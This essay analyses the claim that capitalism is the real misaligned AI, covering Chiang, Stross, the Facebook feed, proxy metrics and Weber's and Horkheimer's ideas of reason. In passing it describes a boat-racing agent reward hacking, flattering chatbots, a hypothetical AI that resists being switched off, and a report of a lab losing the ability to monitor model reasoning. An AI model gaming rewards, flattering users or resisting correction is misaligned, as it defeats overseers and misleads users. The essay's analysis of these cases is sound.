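# Is capitalism the real misaligned AI? The claim that fear of AI displaces criticism of capitalism

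## What the claim says and where it came from

"Capitalism is the real misaligned AI" is a slogan from the debate over whether artificial intelligence endangers humanity. Some computer scientists and philosophers fear that a future AI, far more capable than people, might destroy civilization in pursuing a goal nobody meant to give it. Critics, many of them on the political left, answer that corporations are already powerful artificial things with the wrong goals. They argue that the fear of runaway AI is at bottom a fear of capitalism, and that talking about runaway machines keeps people from criticizing the economy. The best-known statement of the idea is a December 2017 essay by Ted Chiang, the American science-fiction writer whose "Story of Your Life" became the film *Arrival*.

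### Chiang's strawberry picker

Chiang (2017) wrote *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* after BuzzFeed asked a group of writers to consider the forces that shaped 2017. The essay opens with a warning from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who imagined an AI given the job of picking strawberries. The AI redesigns itself to pick more of them, and eventually finds that the best way to do so is to destroy civilization and cover the whole Earth in strawberry fields. It has no malice, and human extinction is a side effect. Other people tell the same story about paperclips, so writers on AI often call such a machine a "paperclip maximizer".

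Most people find this absurd, but Chiang suggests that so many technologists find it plausible because they already run entities that operate this way. The strawberry picker grows exponentially and wipes out its competitors until it has a monopoly, which is what every start-up would like to do. Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, so it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Facebook's motto was once "Move fast and break things". Chiang also sees a similarity in the lack of outside control. People who tell AI disaster stories assume that no off switch will help, and people in technology have assumed since the 1990s that governments have no business regulating the internet.

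The essay centres on what psychologists call insight, a person's ability to recognize their own condition or the patterns in their own behaviour. Chiang used to find it odd that these imaginary AIs could solve problems no human could, yet never considered whether what they were doing was a good idea. Then he noticed that machines without insight already surround us, and that we call them corporations. He grants that corporations don't run themselves and that the people in charge presumably have insight. But he argues that capitalism doesn't reward them for using it, and erodes it by requiring them to replace their own judgment of what is good with "whatever the market decides".

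Chiang's conclusion is milder than his reputation suggests. He wants companies to have the kind of wake-up call that makes individuals rethink their priorities, and he says outright that he is not asking them to abandon capitalism, only to practise it differently.

### Stross and the "slow AI"

Others drew the comparison too. Five months before Chiang's essay, the blog Omniorthogonal (2017) had contrasted hypothetical paperclip maximizers with "the all too real money and power maximizers that already exist". In the same month as the essay, the British novelist Charles Stross built a keynote around the comparison at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. Stross later told a commenter that he had come across Chiang's essay halfway through writing the talk, and that he had been working on the theme since 2010.

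Stross (2018), in *Dude, you broke the future!*, the published text of the talk, dates the invention of artificial intelligence to between 1553 and 1844, the year the British Joint Stock Companies Act let anyone register a company for a fee. Stross calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs" because they are artificial, the law treats them as persons, they have goals, and they can replace any of their human parts, including the chief executive. Whatever a company makes, it must also bring in revenue, or it goes bankrupt or a bigger company takes it over. Stross relates this to instrumental convergence, a term from AI theory which means that agents with different final goals need the same means. He describes Tesla as a battery maximizer and SpaceX as a maximizer of payloads in orbit, but both need money as mammals need to breathe. He calls Musk "mirror-blind" for worrying about paperclip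 maximizers while running companies that Stross considers examples of them.

Stross uses the likeness differently from Chiang. He treats the history of the corporation as evidence about how goal-driven machines behave and how far societies can restrain them. Regulators made cars safer, with seat belts and crumple zones, but they also fail, because people from the industry end up running the agency or because the technology changes faster than the rules. Stross uses this record to forecast what corporations, which he considers an older, slower kind of AI, will do with the computer-based kind: propaganda aimed at individual voters, faked video, apps tuned by machine learning to be addictive, and, in his worst case, a phone game that rewards players for mob violence.

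Stross does not believe in superintelligence. He calls transhumanism, the movement that looks forward to self-improving AI and the uploading of minds, "a warmed-over Christian heresy", and in 2017 he saw little evidence that human-like, self-directed AI was coming. But he dismisses these ideas before he discusses corporations, and on other grounds. Comparing AI with companies gives him more reasons to worry about AI.

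### The remark of 2021

The sentence people now quote most often comes from a March 2021 podcast in which the journalist Ezra Klein interviewed Chiang. According to Olsen, in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, Klein asked whether we should fear superintelligent AI that replicates itself. Chiang replied that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism", and that the same is true of most fears of technology. The blog post *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism* gives the rest of his answer. Chiang imagines a world run on the principles of a Scandinavian country, with universal health care, child care for everyone and perhaps a basic income. He thinks people would fear new technology much less in that world, because most of what they fear now is that companies will use it to cut costs by laying them off.

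This is a good test of fears about work, but it doesn't address the fear Klein had asked about. If a strawberry-picking AI covered the Earth in fruit, it would cover Denmark too, and a generous welfare state would not protect the Danes. Chiang did say "most fears", and he answered the remaining one separately, with an argument about computers rather than capitalism. In a *New Yorker* essay from the same period, he argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which programs keep designing better versions of themselves, is implausible.

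### The basic terms

An AI system is aligned when it pursues what the people it serves or affects want, and misaligned when it pursues something else. A chatbot that flatters a user who wants a true answer is a small, everyday example of misalignment. Misalignment often starts with a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want. Social-media companies cannot easily measure whether a feed does anyone good, so their software selects for how long people look at it, even though horrifying content holds attention at least as well as pleasant content.

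Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. AlphaGo Zero, which became the world's best Go player within days by playing against itself, was not a superintelligence because it could only play Go. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The strawberry scenario fits this definition, but even a severe stock-market crash does not.

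Capitalism here means an economy of privately owned capital, production for profit and competition in markets. For example, investors own Uber, which exists to earn them a return and spent heavily to drive rival taxi firms out of business. Chiang uses the word more narrowly. In a later *New Yorker* essay, "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?" (2023), he says he means an arrangement in which people with money profit from the effort of others and hold power over them, and that he doesn't object to buying and selling as such.

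### Four claims and a further step

With these terms in hand, it becomes possible to see how much the slogan runs together. It contains at least four claims:

- The resemblance claim: companies and markets behave in important ways like the misaligned AI that people fear.
- The projection claim: technology leaders fear superintelligence because they see their own conduct in it.
- The displacement claim: attention to AI risk takes attention away from criticism of capitalism or from present harms. (This became a common complaint in 2023.)
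- The root-cause claim: AI is dangerous mainly because of the economic system that builds it.

Some people go further and conclude from one of these claims that AI itself poses no serious danger. Others don't, and people who share the slogan often disagree on this point without noticing.

The media scholar Nick Couldry used the slogan as the title of his Jacobin article, *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (2026), but he does not claim that fear of AI displaces criticism of capitalism. He starts with two resignations in September 2026, by OpenAI's safety officer and a developer at Anthropic, who each thought their company was not taking the risk to human survival seriously. "Those fears were not hype," Couldry writes. He cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had conceded that the company was losing its ability to check its models by reading their written-out reasoning.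 Pachocki still proposed only to pace the work on AI that improves itself, because a company that gave it up would fall behind. Couldry sees this argument about competition as a symptom of capitalism. This is a strong form of the root-cause claim, and it depends on the danger being real.

*The Capitalist Alignment Problem*, a Substack post, says that getting AI to share human values is an important problem and also "a special case of the larger alignment problem" that capitalism has always had. The post claims that AI and capitalism are alike, but it doesn't dismiss the fear of AI or offer a psychological explanation for it. Owocki and Schmachtenberger go further in *Aligned Economic Systems*. They write that the global financial system is a misaligned superintelligence, and that "This is not metaphor." Part of their case is that the price mechanism can in principle carry out any computation.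 Even if it can, that doesn't show that the financial system is superintelligent or has bad aims, because the same is true of a laptop.

Others apply the root-cause claim to only some of AI's problems. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems From its Capitalism Problems*, quote Chiang's 2021 remark and then try to sort complaints about AI into those caused by capitalism and those caused by the technology. Suppose a medical practice buys an AI assistant that saves its doctors time. The doctors could spend that time with their patients, or the managers could give one doctor five times the patients and fire the other four. Market forces determine which happens, not the software. Factual errors, however, are a fault of the technology. The distinction is useful but not always clear. They classify flattery as a technological problem but attribute it to the developers'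 choice to train models that please users, which looks much like a commercial motive.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. A burglar may fit heavy locks on his own door because he projects his own motives onto everyone else, but other burglars still exist. Similarly, the projection claim could be true of every executive in California and the strawberry-picking AI could still be possible. The displacement claim is about how people divide their attention, and does not bear on how large either danger is. The resemblance between corporations and AI is not a natural reason to dismiss the danger from AI either. Chiang finds it ironic that people hope to build "friendly" AI when society has failed to teach corporations any ethics, but if that failure is as complete as he thinks, it is a reason to expect failure with AI as well. And anyone who applies the root-cause claim to extinction,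 as Couldry does, cannot also dismiss that danger, since capitalism cannot be the cause of a danger that does not exist.

### Which claims Chiang makes

Chiang plainly asserts both resemblance and projection, and his essay rests on these two claims. He makes the projection claim explicitly in the essay's most famous line, that Silicon Valley's capitalists have unconsciously created "a devil in their own image".

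Chiang writes that it would be tempting to call the warnings a ploy by Google and Facebook to distract the public from their trade in user data. But he notes that Mark Zuckerberg, who would gain most from such a ploy, was complacent about AI, and he concludes that the fears are "probably genuine". His only remaining suggestion of displacement is a remark that friendly AI is more fun to think about than industry regulation.

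The root-cause claim barely appears in 2017. It appears clearly in the podcast answer and is fully stated in the *New Yorker* essay of May 2023. Idiolect's *Capitalism is the machine* (2024) reprints the essay's key passage: AI "is dangerous inasmuch as it increases the power of capitalism", and the doomsday to fear is one in which corporations use AI to ruin the environment and the working class.

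Readers disagree about whether Chiang dismisses the danger of AI. In *Two excellent contemporary writers*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2018) takes Chiang to reason that superintelligent AI and capitalism both optimize for the wrong thing, that only capitalism exists at present, and that therefore only capitalism is a real danger. Häggström calls this a non sequitur, and it would be one if that were Chiang's argument. Commenters had the same disagreement beneath Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's hostile reply to Chiang's essay. One of them, komponisto, objected that Chiang's argument "is really about capitalism, not AI". On this reading, Chiang says that capitalism is dangerous for the reasons billionaires give for fearing AI, and one can accept that and fear both. Another, pontifex,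 thought it obvious that Chiang was calling AI a distraction.

Komponisto is right about the main argument, since Chiang never states the inference that Häggström attributes to him. But Chiang does dismiss the danger from AI in passing. He says that the doomsayers' sincerity does not mean their fears "reflect a real threat", and that there is no need to worry about DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. His reasons have nothing to do with corporations. One is that superintelligence is so vague a notion that it might as well be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician who only proves theorems. The other is that AlphaGo Zero's methods were of no use for physical tasks, and that a robot able to walk into a kitchen and scramble some eggs was still a long way off. These grounds are thin, and his argument about capitalism does not need the dismissal. By 2023 he had softened his position, saying he was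 not very convinced that an AI might develop goals of its own and resist being turned off.

The essay's headline, which Alexander cites as "The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism", probably led some readers to see the whole essay as a dismissal of the danger from AI. Stross's talk had no such headline but was misread almost as badly. Within days, Boing Boing (2017) credited him with the view that business leaders project their fears of their own companies onto computers, though by "mirror-blind" he meant only that Musk fails to notice the likeness between the two. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2018) summarized the talk as "don't worry about AI; corporations are already the runaway artificial entity", but Stross had spent the last third of it on new kinds of AI that he thought would warp society worse than corporations had.

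## In what sense a company or a market can be misaligned

Chiang compares corporations with the strawberry picker on only a few points. Most things resemble each other on a few points, so the resemblance claim needs a stricter form before anyone can test it. The strawberry picker is frightening because four things are true of it at once. A company or a market is misaligned in the same sense if all four are true of it too:

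- It has a stable target, such as profit or a score, which survives changes of staff and circumstances.
- It has the power to move the world a long way towards that target.
- It is indifferent to everything else, which counts only as a means or an obstacle.
- It resists correction, so that when people notice the harm and try to stop it, it carries on or gets round them.

The story works only if the picker has all four properties. If its goal kept changing, it would never cover the Earth, and if it had no power, it would spoil only one field. If it gave any weight to people, it would leave them room to live. If it accepted correction, its owner could switch it off the first time it dug up a road.

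### From the firm to the whole economy

A single firm comes closest to having a target, because the need for revenue that Stross described persists when chief executives change. Even so, a founder who controls the votes can give up profit for years, and managers sometimes prefer a bigger company to a more profitable one. Few firms have much power. A bakery that poisons its customers, for example, harms one neighbourhood and then closes. Firms are also not wholly indifferent, because they consist of people who sometimes act on their consciences. Courts, regulators and competitors also correct firms every day.

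A market has more power than most of the firms in it, but it has no target. Wheat farmers want a high price and bakers want a low one, and the resulting price is nobody's goal. Saying that a market aims to satisfy whoever will pay only describes how things turn out. Markets fit the condition of indifference better than firms do. A price reflects what buyers will pay and what sellers must spend, so harm to anyone else doesn't affect it unless a law makes somebody pay for the harm. Governments correct markets with taxes, licences and bans, though trade can continue despite a ban. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* points out that a massive black market grew in the Soviet Union to meet demands the planners had missed.

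Capitalism as a whole has more power than a company or a market, but it is harder to say what it pursues. Denmark and the United States both have private capital, production for profit and competition, yet what the system leaves out depends heavily on each country's laws. Nobody can switch capitalism off, but legislatures have banned child labour and shortened the working day without abolishing it. People who call capitalism a superintelligence with the wrong goal are probably combining the goal of a single firm with the power of the whole economy.

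### A feed tuned for engagement

Facebook's News Feed is a good test because journalists obtained the company's internal documents about it. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* investigation (Hagey and Horwitz 2021), describes a change that Mark Zuckerberg announced in January 2018. He said the feed would encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family, and that he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. According to the documents, another motive was that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook altogether.

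Facebook's engineers used points to measure meaningful interaction. A like earned one point, a reaction such as an angry face earned five, and a significant comment earned 30, with multipliers for how well the people knew each other. The software then arranged each feed to maximize points, so a furious argument scored far higher than a photograph that people quietly enjoyed. A BuzzFeed post about things white people are "guilty of saying" drew 16,000 comments, many from readers attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. One Polish party's social-media team estimated that the change had caused its posts to go from half negative to 80% negative.

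In 2018 Facebook changed the measure its feed optimized and accepted a fall in time spent, whereas a strawberry-picking AI with a fixed goal would not change its own target. Facebook's underlying goal of getting people to keep coming back stayed the same, because advertisers paid for their attention and supplied nearly all of the company's $86 billion revenue in 2020. The change served that goal by slowing the fall in comments and mostly improving the number of daily users.

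Facebook had nearly three billion users, and some European parties told the company they had shifted their policies to do better in the feed. Its power over how people feel seems much smaller, at least on average. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* reports the results of randomized experiments. People who left Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 US election improved by 0.060 standard deviations on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety, compared with people who left for one week. That would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The improvement from leaving Instagram was 0.041 standard deviations, and women under 25 accounted for most of it, so a small average can hide larger effects on some groups.

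In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's engagement-based feed shows users what they want. They collected the ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest tweets from accounts each user followed. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger than those in the chronological list (by 0.75 standard deviations), and users said they wanted them less. Over tweets of all kinds, though, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection. Engagement is therefore a poor measure of which political tweets people want, but a passable one for other tweets. What people want may also not be good for society. When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by users' stated preferences, hostility between the political camps fell, but almost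 entirely because tweets from the other side disappeared.

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues let people choose which values, such as caring or achievement, their own Twitter feeds should favour. The resulting order was almost unrelated to the engagement-based one, with an average correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This shows how little of what people say they value gets into a ranking based on clicks, though it doesn't prove that the original feed did any harm.

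Facebook's managers gave some weight to values other than MSI, the points score. They employed a team to reduce misinformation and abuse, and in spring 2020 they removed part of the boost for widely reshared posts on civic and health topics. When Anna Stepanov, who led work on the problem, proposed extending this change to other subjects, Zuckerberg was willing to test it. But she told colleagues, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", meaning that the company would not extend the change if doing so lowered the score much.

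As for correction, Facebook's own researchers had warned since 2018 that its feed was making people angrier. Lawyers for American school districts allege that Meta, Facebook's parent company, stopped a 2020 study after finding that people who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). One employee reportedly compared keeping quiet about such findings to what tobacco companies did. Meta says it ended the study because the method was flawed.

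Outsiders have had more success, though for a long time the penalties were small. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health. Ortutay and Yu (2026), in *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*, put the total bill in that case at $942 million, which is less than six days of Meta's 2025 profit, and the share price hardly moved. Meta said it would appeal. Later in August it settled with 52 attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, more than a quarter of a year's profit, without admitting wrongdoing. ABC7 New York's *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, explain that teenagers will also be able to switch to a chronological feed and that an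 independent auditor will check that Meta complies. About $5 billion depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations, presumably because a company that restricts teenagers on its own may lose them to its rivals.

This is far from a machine that no one can stop. But the settlement came eight years after the first warnings about the feed, covers teenagers' use rather than political anger, and does not restrict infinite scrolling. The feed meets all four conditions to some degree, but each less fully than the strawberry picker does.

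### When indifference does no harm

Companies can serve people well while being indifferent to them, which makes the resemblance claim harder to defend. *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* notes that the managers of car-parts shops in a market economy are no kinder or wiser than Soviet planners, yet anyone can buy a replacement windscreen wiper blade. If bad weather breaks more blades, the price rises and factories make more. Each shop may care only about profit, but its customers can tell whether a wiper works and can go elsewhere if it doesn't, so the easiest way to make money is to sell good wipers.

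Competition can serve a buyer well even when every seller is biased. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) describes a doctor who consults AI models supplied by drug companies, each biased towards its maker's products. Because the biases differ, they cancel out on average if all the relevant companies take part, and the doctor can do as well as with one perfectly aligned model. This requires the doctor's interests to be close to some weighted average of the models' goals. The condition fails when the sellers all share a bias, and drug companies do share one, since they all gain if the doctor prescribes something rather than nothing.

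Purdue Pharma played down the addictiveness of its painkiller OxyContin. It could not have sold so much of the drug without the doctors who prescribed it, the pharmacies that filled the prescriptions, and the McKinsey consultants who suggested paying distributors a rebate for each customer who overdosed. Each had a reason to sell what people would pay for, so no conspiracy was necessary. A reader of *The Capitalist Alignment Problem* replied that the market had, if anything, served consumers' preferences too well, and that the real misalignment was between people's desires and their own good. This is a fair point about addiction, but it understates the seller's responsibility. Purdue and some of its executives pleaded guilty to crimes, and choices based on false information are poor evidence of what people wanted.

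### Quotas and survival rates

In an old joke about Soviet planning, a nail factory that must produce a certain weight of nails makes a single enormous one. When the planners set a number of nails instead, the factory makes millions of useless pins. It meets its target both times. The Soviet shortage of windshield wipers was a real case of the same problem. An American professor who visited in 1989 found that local drivers' cars had no wipers, because thieves took them and the owners could hardly ever find new ones. Soviet factories could make wiper blades, and no private owner made money from the shortage, but the planners had neither the information nor the incentive to order enough.

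The same thing can happen in hospitals. Newark Beth Israel Medical Center, a non-profit hospital in New Jersey, transplanted 38 hearts in 2018, and six of the patients died within a year. A seventh patient, Darryl Young, never woke up from his operation. His death within a year of it would have lowered the programme's one-year survival rate to 81.6%, compared with 91.5% nationally. Federal regulators used this rate to decide which programmes to audit, and could stop Medicare, the public insurer, from paying for transplants. ProPublica, an investigative news organization, obtained recordings in which the programme's director, Mark Zucker, told colleagues to keep Young alive until at least June 30, when the next official report was due. He also warned them not to offer the family comfort care until a year had passed. Zucker called this "very, very unethical" but practical, since a programme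 that closed would save nobody. Other centres protected their rates by turning away the sickest patients.

Running a large organization by a proxy objective is enough to cause this kind of failure, even without capitalism. The threat came from a public insurer trying to protect patients. A critic of capitalism could point out that an American hospital needs money too, and charged about $1.4 million for a heart transplant at the time, but the same threat would have worked on a hospital in a fully public system.

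Capitalism makes profit an unusually hard proxy to change. A federal rule finalized in 2019 stopped making Medicare payments depend on survival figures, and Soviet planners could always set a different quota. No official can replace profit in the same way, because nobody assigned it, and a firm that ignored it for long would lose its investors or go bankrupt. Governments can only change which activities are profitable, and they have to do that separately for each harm.

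### Aligned to whom?

A Substack essay called *Aligned to Whom* rejects the word "misaligned". It argues that capitalism is among the most precisely aligned systems people have ever built, and that it serves the owners of capital. The essay takes literally the economist Milton Friedman's 1970 claim that the one social responsibility of business is to increase its profits. On this view, the social media feed never failed its users, because it was meant to capture their attention for advertisers, not to serve them. The essay adds that a system can work as intended and still do harm.

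This improves on the slogan because a thing can be aligned or misaligned only in relation to particular people. The feed can serve shareholders and advertisers well and still be misaligned with the people who scroll through it. This also changes the remedy. If the problem is a conflict of interests, a better formula won't end it, and the people harmed need some power over the decision. The essay argues that wider benefits mostly came about this way. Voting rights and the weekend, for example, came largely because people organized until refusing them was worse for those in power than giving in, although elites granted some reforms for their own reasons.

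The word "precisely" is too strong, however, as one of the essay's own examples shows. In 2016 OpenAI trained an AI agent to maximize its score in a boat-racing game. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, often on fire, scoring about a fifth more than human players without finishing the race. This served nobody's interests, including OpenAI's. Facebook's points system failed in a similar way. Managers wanted it to get friends talking to one another, but it led to strangers shouting, and within months users were saying in the company's own surveys that their feeds had become worse.

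An institution can harm outsiders while doing what its owners want, or it can fail to do even what its owners want. Most complaints about corporations concern the first kind of failure. The strawberry picker is an extreme case of the second, since it buries the farmer who bought it along with everyone else. People who compare capitalism to misaligned AI often don't distinguish the two.

### Modelling capital as an AI

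In *Capital as Artificial Intelligence*, Carissimo and Korecki (2024) try to express the comparison mathematically. They borrow the terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward. In their model, each unit of money lets its holder observe certain things and take certain actions, some of which produce more money. A person, company or nation that controls a bundle of units is an "agent of capital". The agent tries to maximize the sum of its future gains, counting a gain of r at time t as γᵗ × r. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and an agent with a low γ gives most weight to gains in the near future.

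So far this could describe any investor. Carissimo and Korecki make the link with AI through how agents choose. Some agents calculate, which the two treat as a form of optimization, while others rely on things the two think nobody can quantify, such as ethical convictions. They conclude that capital is artificially intelligent to the extent that optimization drives its decisions. A stock exchange full of trading algorithms would then be more of an AI than a village market. This is the most useful idea in the paper, because it makes the resemblance a matter of degree and explains why replacing human judgment with software would increase it.

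The model does not show that capital has a goal, because it assumes the drive to accumulate in Proposition 10. Carissimo and Korecki concede that maximizing capital is not well defined, since the available actions change as the world does. They use no data and leave testing the model against events such as economic crises to later work. They show that the language of reinforcement learning can describe capital, but it could also describe a squirrel storing nuts in much the same terms. This is a much weaker claim than that real economies behave like the model.

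A good objection to the usual defence of markets is that prices, which are supposed to show producers what people want, also change what people want. In a bubble, for example, buyers rush to own something because its price is rising. A high price is then weak evidence that the market is meeting a need people would have had anyway.

### What insiders knew

The comparison is most convincing about how organizations treat what their members know. People at Facebook and the Newark hospital had plenty of the insight that Chiang thought corporations lack. Facebook's data scientists wrote memos about the anger, and Zucker described his plan at the hospital as immoral while he was carrying it out. Their knowledge changed little because other people judged each organization by a number, and acting on what they knew would have made that number worse. The German sociologist Max Weber called this kind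 of reasoning formal rationality, meaning exact calculation without examination of the ends it serves.

In both cases, the strongest pressure to change came from people who were not held to the number. After ProPublica's articles, federal inspectors found that the Newark programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", and the hospital had to submit plans of correction. The hospital disputed some of the findings, but ProPublica later reported that it had carried out the plans and was still transplanting hearts. Meta agreed to an outside auditor only after the states took it to trial.

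## Weber and the Frankfurt School on reason without ends

Mark Zucker's plan at the Newark hospital was wrong by his own account, even though it made sense by the numbers. Max Weber (1864–1920) expected modern life to produce many such conflicts, because its institutions run on calculation, which cannot determine what people should aim for. In the next generation, a group of German philosophers called the Frankfurt School turned his diagnosis into a criticism of modern reason. The technology critic Evgeny Morozov still draws on this tradition, and some people who compare AI with capitalism treat both as products of instrumental reason, the pursuit of efficient means without examining the ends they serve. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an argument about superintelligence in 2012 that looks very similar to this idea.

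### Weber's two distinctions

Weber distinguishes two ways of acting rationally. People act with instrumental rationality (*Zweckrationalität*) when they weigh their ends, the means to them and the side effects against one another, as a captain does when he throws cargo overboard to save his ship. They act with value rationality (*Wertrationalität*) when they do something because duty, honour or faith requires it, whatever the consequences, as a captain does when he goes down with his ship out of honour. The first captain would consider the second irrational, and more so the more absolute the second captain's sense of honour was.

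Instrumental rationality in Weber's sense is broader than the strawberry picker's reasoning, because it includes choosing between ends and counting side effects. The picker's reasoning is closer to what Weber called technique. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he describes engineers deciding whether to make a machine part out of iron or platinum. If the question is purely technical, they choose whichever works better. It becomes an economic question when they ask what else people need the platinum for. Technical reasoning covers only one want, and it can be perfectly rational even if nobody has that want, as in Weber's example of someone using the most modern methods to manufacture air.

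Weber's second distinction applies to whole economies. An economy is formally rational to the extent that people can and do calculate in numbers. It is substantively rational to the extent that it provides for people adequately, judged by some ultimate value. That value might be equality, military power or the privileges of an aristocracy.

Capital accounting can be exact and still ignore what people need. In an early form, an investor gave goods to a travelling merchant to sell abroad, and they valued everything in money at the start and again at the end so that they could divide the profit. A modern firm does the same with all its assets in every accounting period. Weber thought the method most exact where firms compete freely, owners control the means of production and workers accept discipline. But it counts only the wants that people can pay to satisfy. A manufacturer choosing between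 baby food and perfume can learn from the accounts which will earn more, but not which people need more. At its most exact, Weber wrote, capital accounting is "absolutely indifferent" to such considerations. People compare companies with the strawberry-picking AI because of this indifference, which Weber described about a century before Chiang did.

Weber did not blame this conflict on greed. The American sociologist Talcott Parsons, in his introduction to *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, stresses Weber's view that modern businessmen are no more acquisitive than anyone else and simply have more opportunities for profit. Nor did Weber expect socialism to remove the conflict. He thought planners could aim directly at meeting people's needs, but could not calculate costs accurately without market prices. He also conceded that the two kinds of rationality had coincided fairly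 well in the decades before he wrote, if the test is whether an economy keeps as many people as possible alive at a basic level. On this account, capitalism is the most thorough case of a problem that every large economy has. This fits the Soviet wiper shortage and the heart transplants better than the slogan does.

### The iron cage

In *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1904–05), Weber argues that Puritans worked methodically because they saw work as a calling from God, and that their habits helped to create modern capitalism. By the time the faith faded, capitalism no longer depended on it, and people now have to work in the way the Puritans had wanted to. At the end of the book, Weber cites a Puritan preacher who said that a saint should wear his concern for worldly goods like a light cloak, which he can throw off at any moment. Weber replies, in his most famous image,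 that fate has turned the cloak into an iron cage.

Weber goes on to say that nobody knows who will live in this cage in future. New prophets may arise, old ideals may revive, or everything may harden into "mechanized petrification". As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Weber* (2007), he describes the people at the end of this development as "Specialist without spirit, sensualist without heart", who imagine that they have reached the highest level of humanity so far.

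The phrase "iron cage" comes from Parsons's 1930 translation. Weber wrote *stahlhartes Gehäuse*, which means a casing or shell as hard as steel. A prisoner in a cage remains the same person and can dream of getting out, whereas a snail grows together with its shell. The German phrase suits Weber's worry better because he was asking what kind of people such an economy would produce.

Weber was also less gloomy than the image suggests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that predictable laws and prices also give people more freedom by letting them plan how to reach their own ends. But he did not think that reason could choose those ends for them. In *Weber, Max (1864–1920)*, Turner and Factor (1998) summarize his view that science could not tell us how to live and that politics was a choice between "warring Gods".

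### Horkheimer on how reason shrank

Max Horkheimer (1895–1973) led the Institute for Social Research, the home of the Frankfurt School. After the Nazis came to power, he moved it to Columbia University in New York, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* recounts. He admired Weber's account of bureaucracy but thought Weber's pessimism about reason was part of the problem.

Horkheimer (1947), in *Eclipse of Reason*, contrasts two ideas of reason. Plato, Aristotle and the German idealists believed in objective reason. They thought the world had a rational order that included human purposes, so people could judge a life by how well it fitted that order. Subjective reason is only a mental faculty, "the ability to calculate probabilities" and so to find the right means to a given end. Objective reason had always included this ability, but Horkheimer argues that over several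 centuries people came to treat it as all of reason. The critical thinking that had discredited superstition went on to discredit the belief that reason could recognize justice or equality as good. Eventually, saying that freedom is better than oppression sounded as meaningless as saying that red is more beautiful than blue.

Horkheimer thought that if reason concerns only means, democracy is left without a defence. When powerful economic groups find a dictatorship useful, the only rational objection anyone can make to them is that the plan might fail or damage the groups' own interests. Horkheimer had already observed in his 1941 essay *End of Reason* that this sort of reason was as indispensable in modern war as it had always been in business.

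Horkheimer's argument is more persuasive as a diagnosis than as a case for returning to objective reason. Even if a society would be safer believing in objective reason, that does not make any version of it true, and Horkheimer admits that the old concepts sound mythological today. Believing in them did not always protect people, either. Aristotle, one of his examples, defended slavery by appealing to the order of nature. But Horkheimer does find a gap in Weber's position. Weber could tell a dictator's supporters what they would lose by their choice and where it would probably lead, but on his own theory he could not show them by reasoning that it was wrong.

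### From mastering nature to mastering people

In Los Angeles during the war, Horkheimer and his fellow exile Theodor Adorno wrote a darker book, *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), to explain the tendencies that "turn cultural progress into its opposite". They argue that people once feared nature and tried to placate it with magic and sacrifice. Enlightenment promised to end that fear by making nature predictable. But to predict and control things, people have to disregard what is particular about each one and treat it as a specimen or a quantity. They then do the same to themselves, because they must suppress their own impulses before they can master the world. Finally, they do it to one another, for example by treating workers as quantities.

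Horkheimer and Adorno use the example of Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his rowers' ears with wax and orders them to tie him to the mast, so he hears the song but cannot move, and they row without hearing it. The trick defeats nature, but it works only because one man commands the rest, and everyone on board gives something up. *AI Sprints* (2025), a paper on research with language models, takes up the part of this argument about quantification, warning that such research may favour kinds of knowledge that are easy to quantify and formalize.

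The argument is weakest where it moves from nature to people. Vaccination programmes treat human bodies as specimens of a type, and fewer children die as a result. Calculation makes it easier to dominate people, but somebody still has to do it, and laws or trade unions can sometimes stop them. Horkheimer and Adorno said they wanted to prepare "a positive conception of enlightenment", not give up on reason, and the Institute for Social Ecology's *Redeeming Reason* (1998) defends them against readers who enlist them in a general attack on reason. The essay quotes Adorno's complaint that the means of domination have grown at the expense of their goal, "a rational human order".

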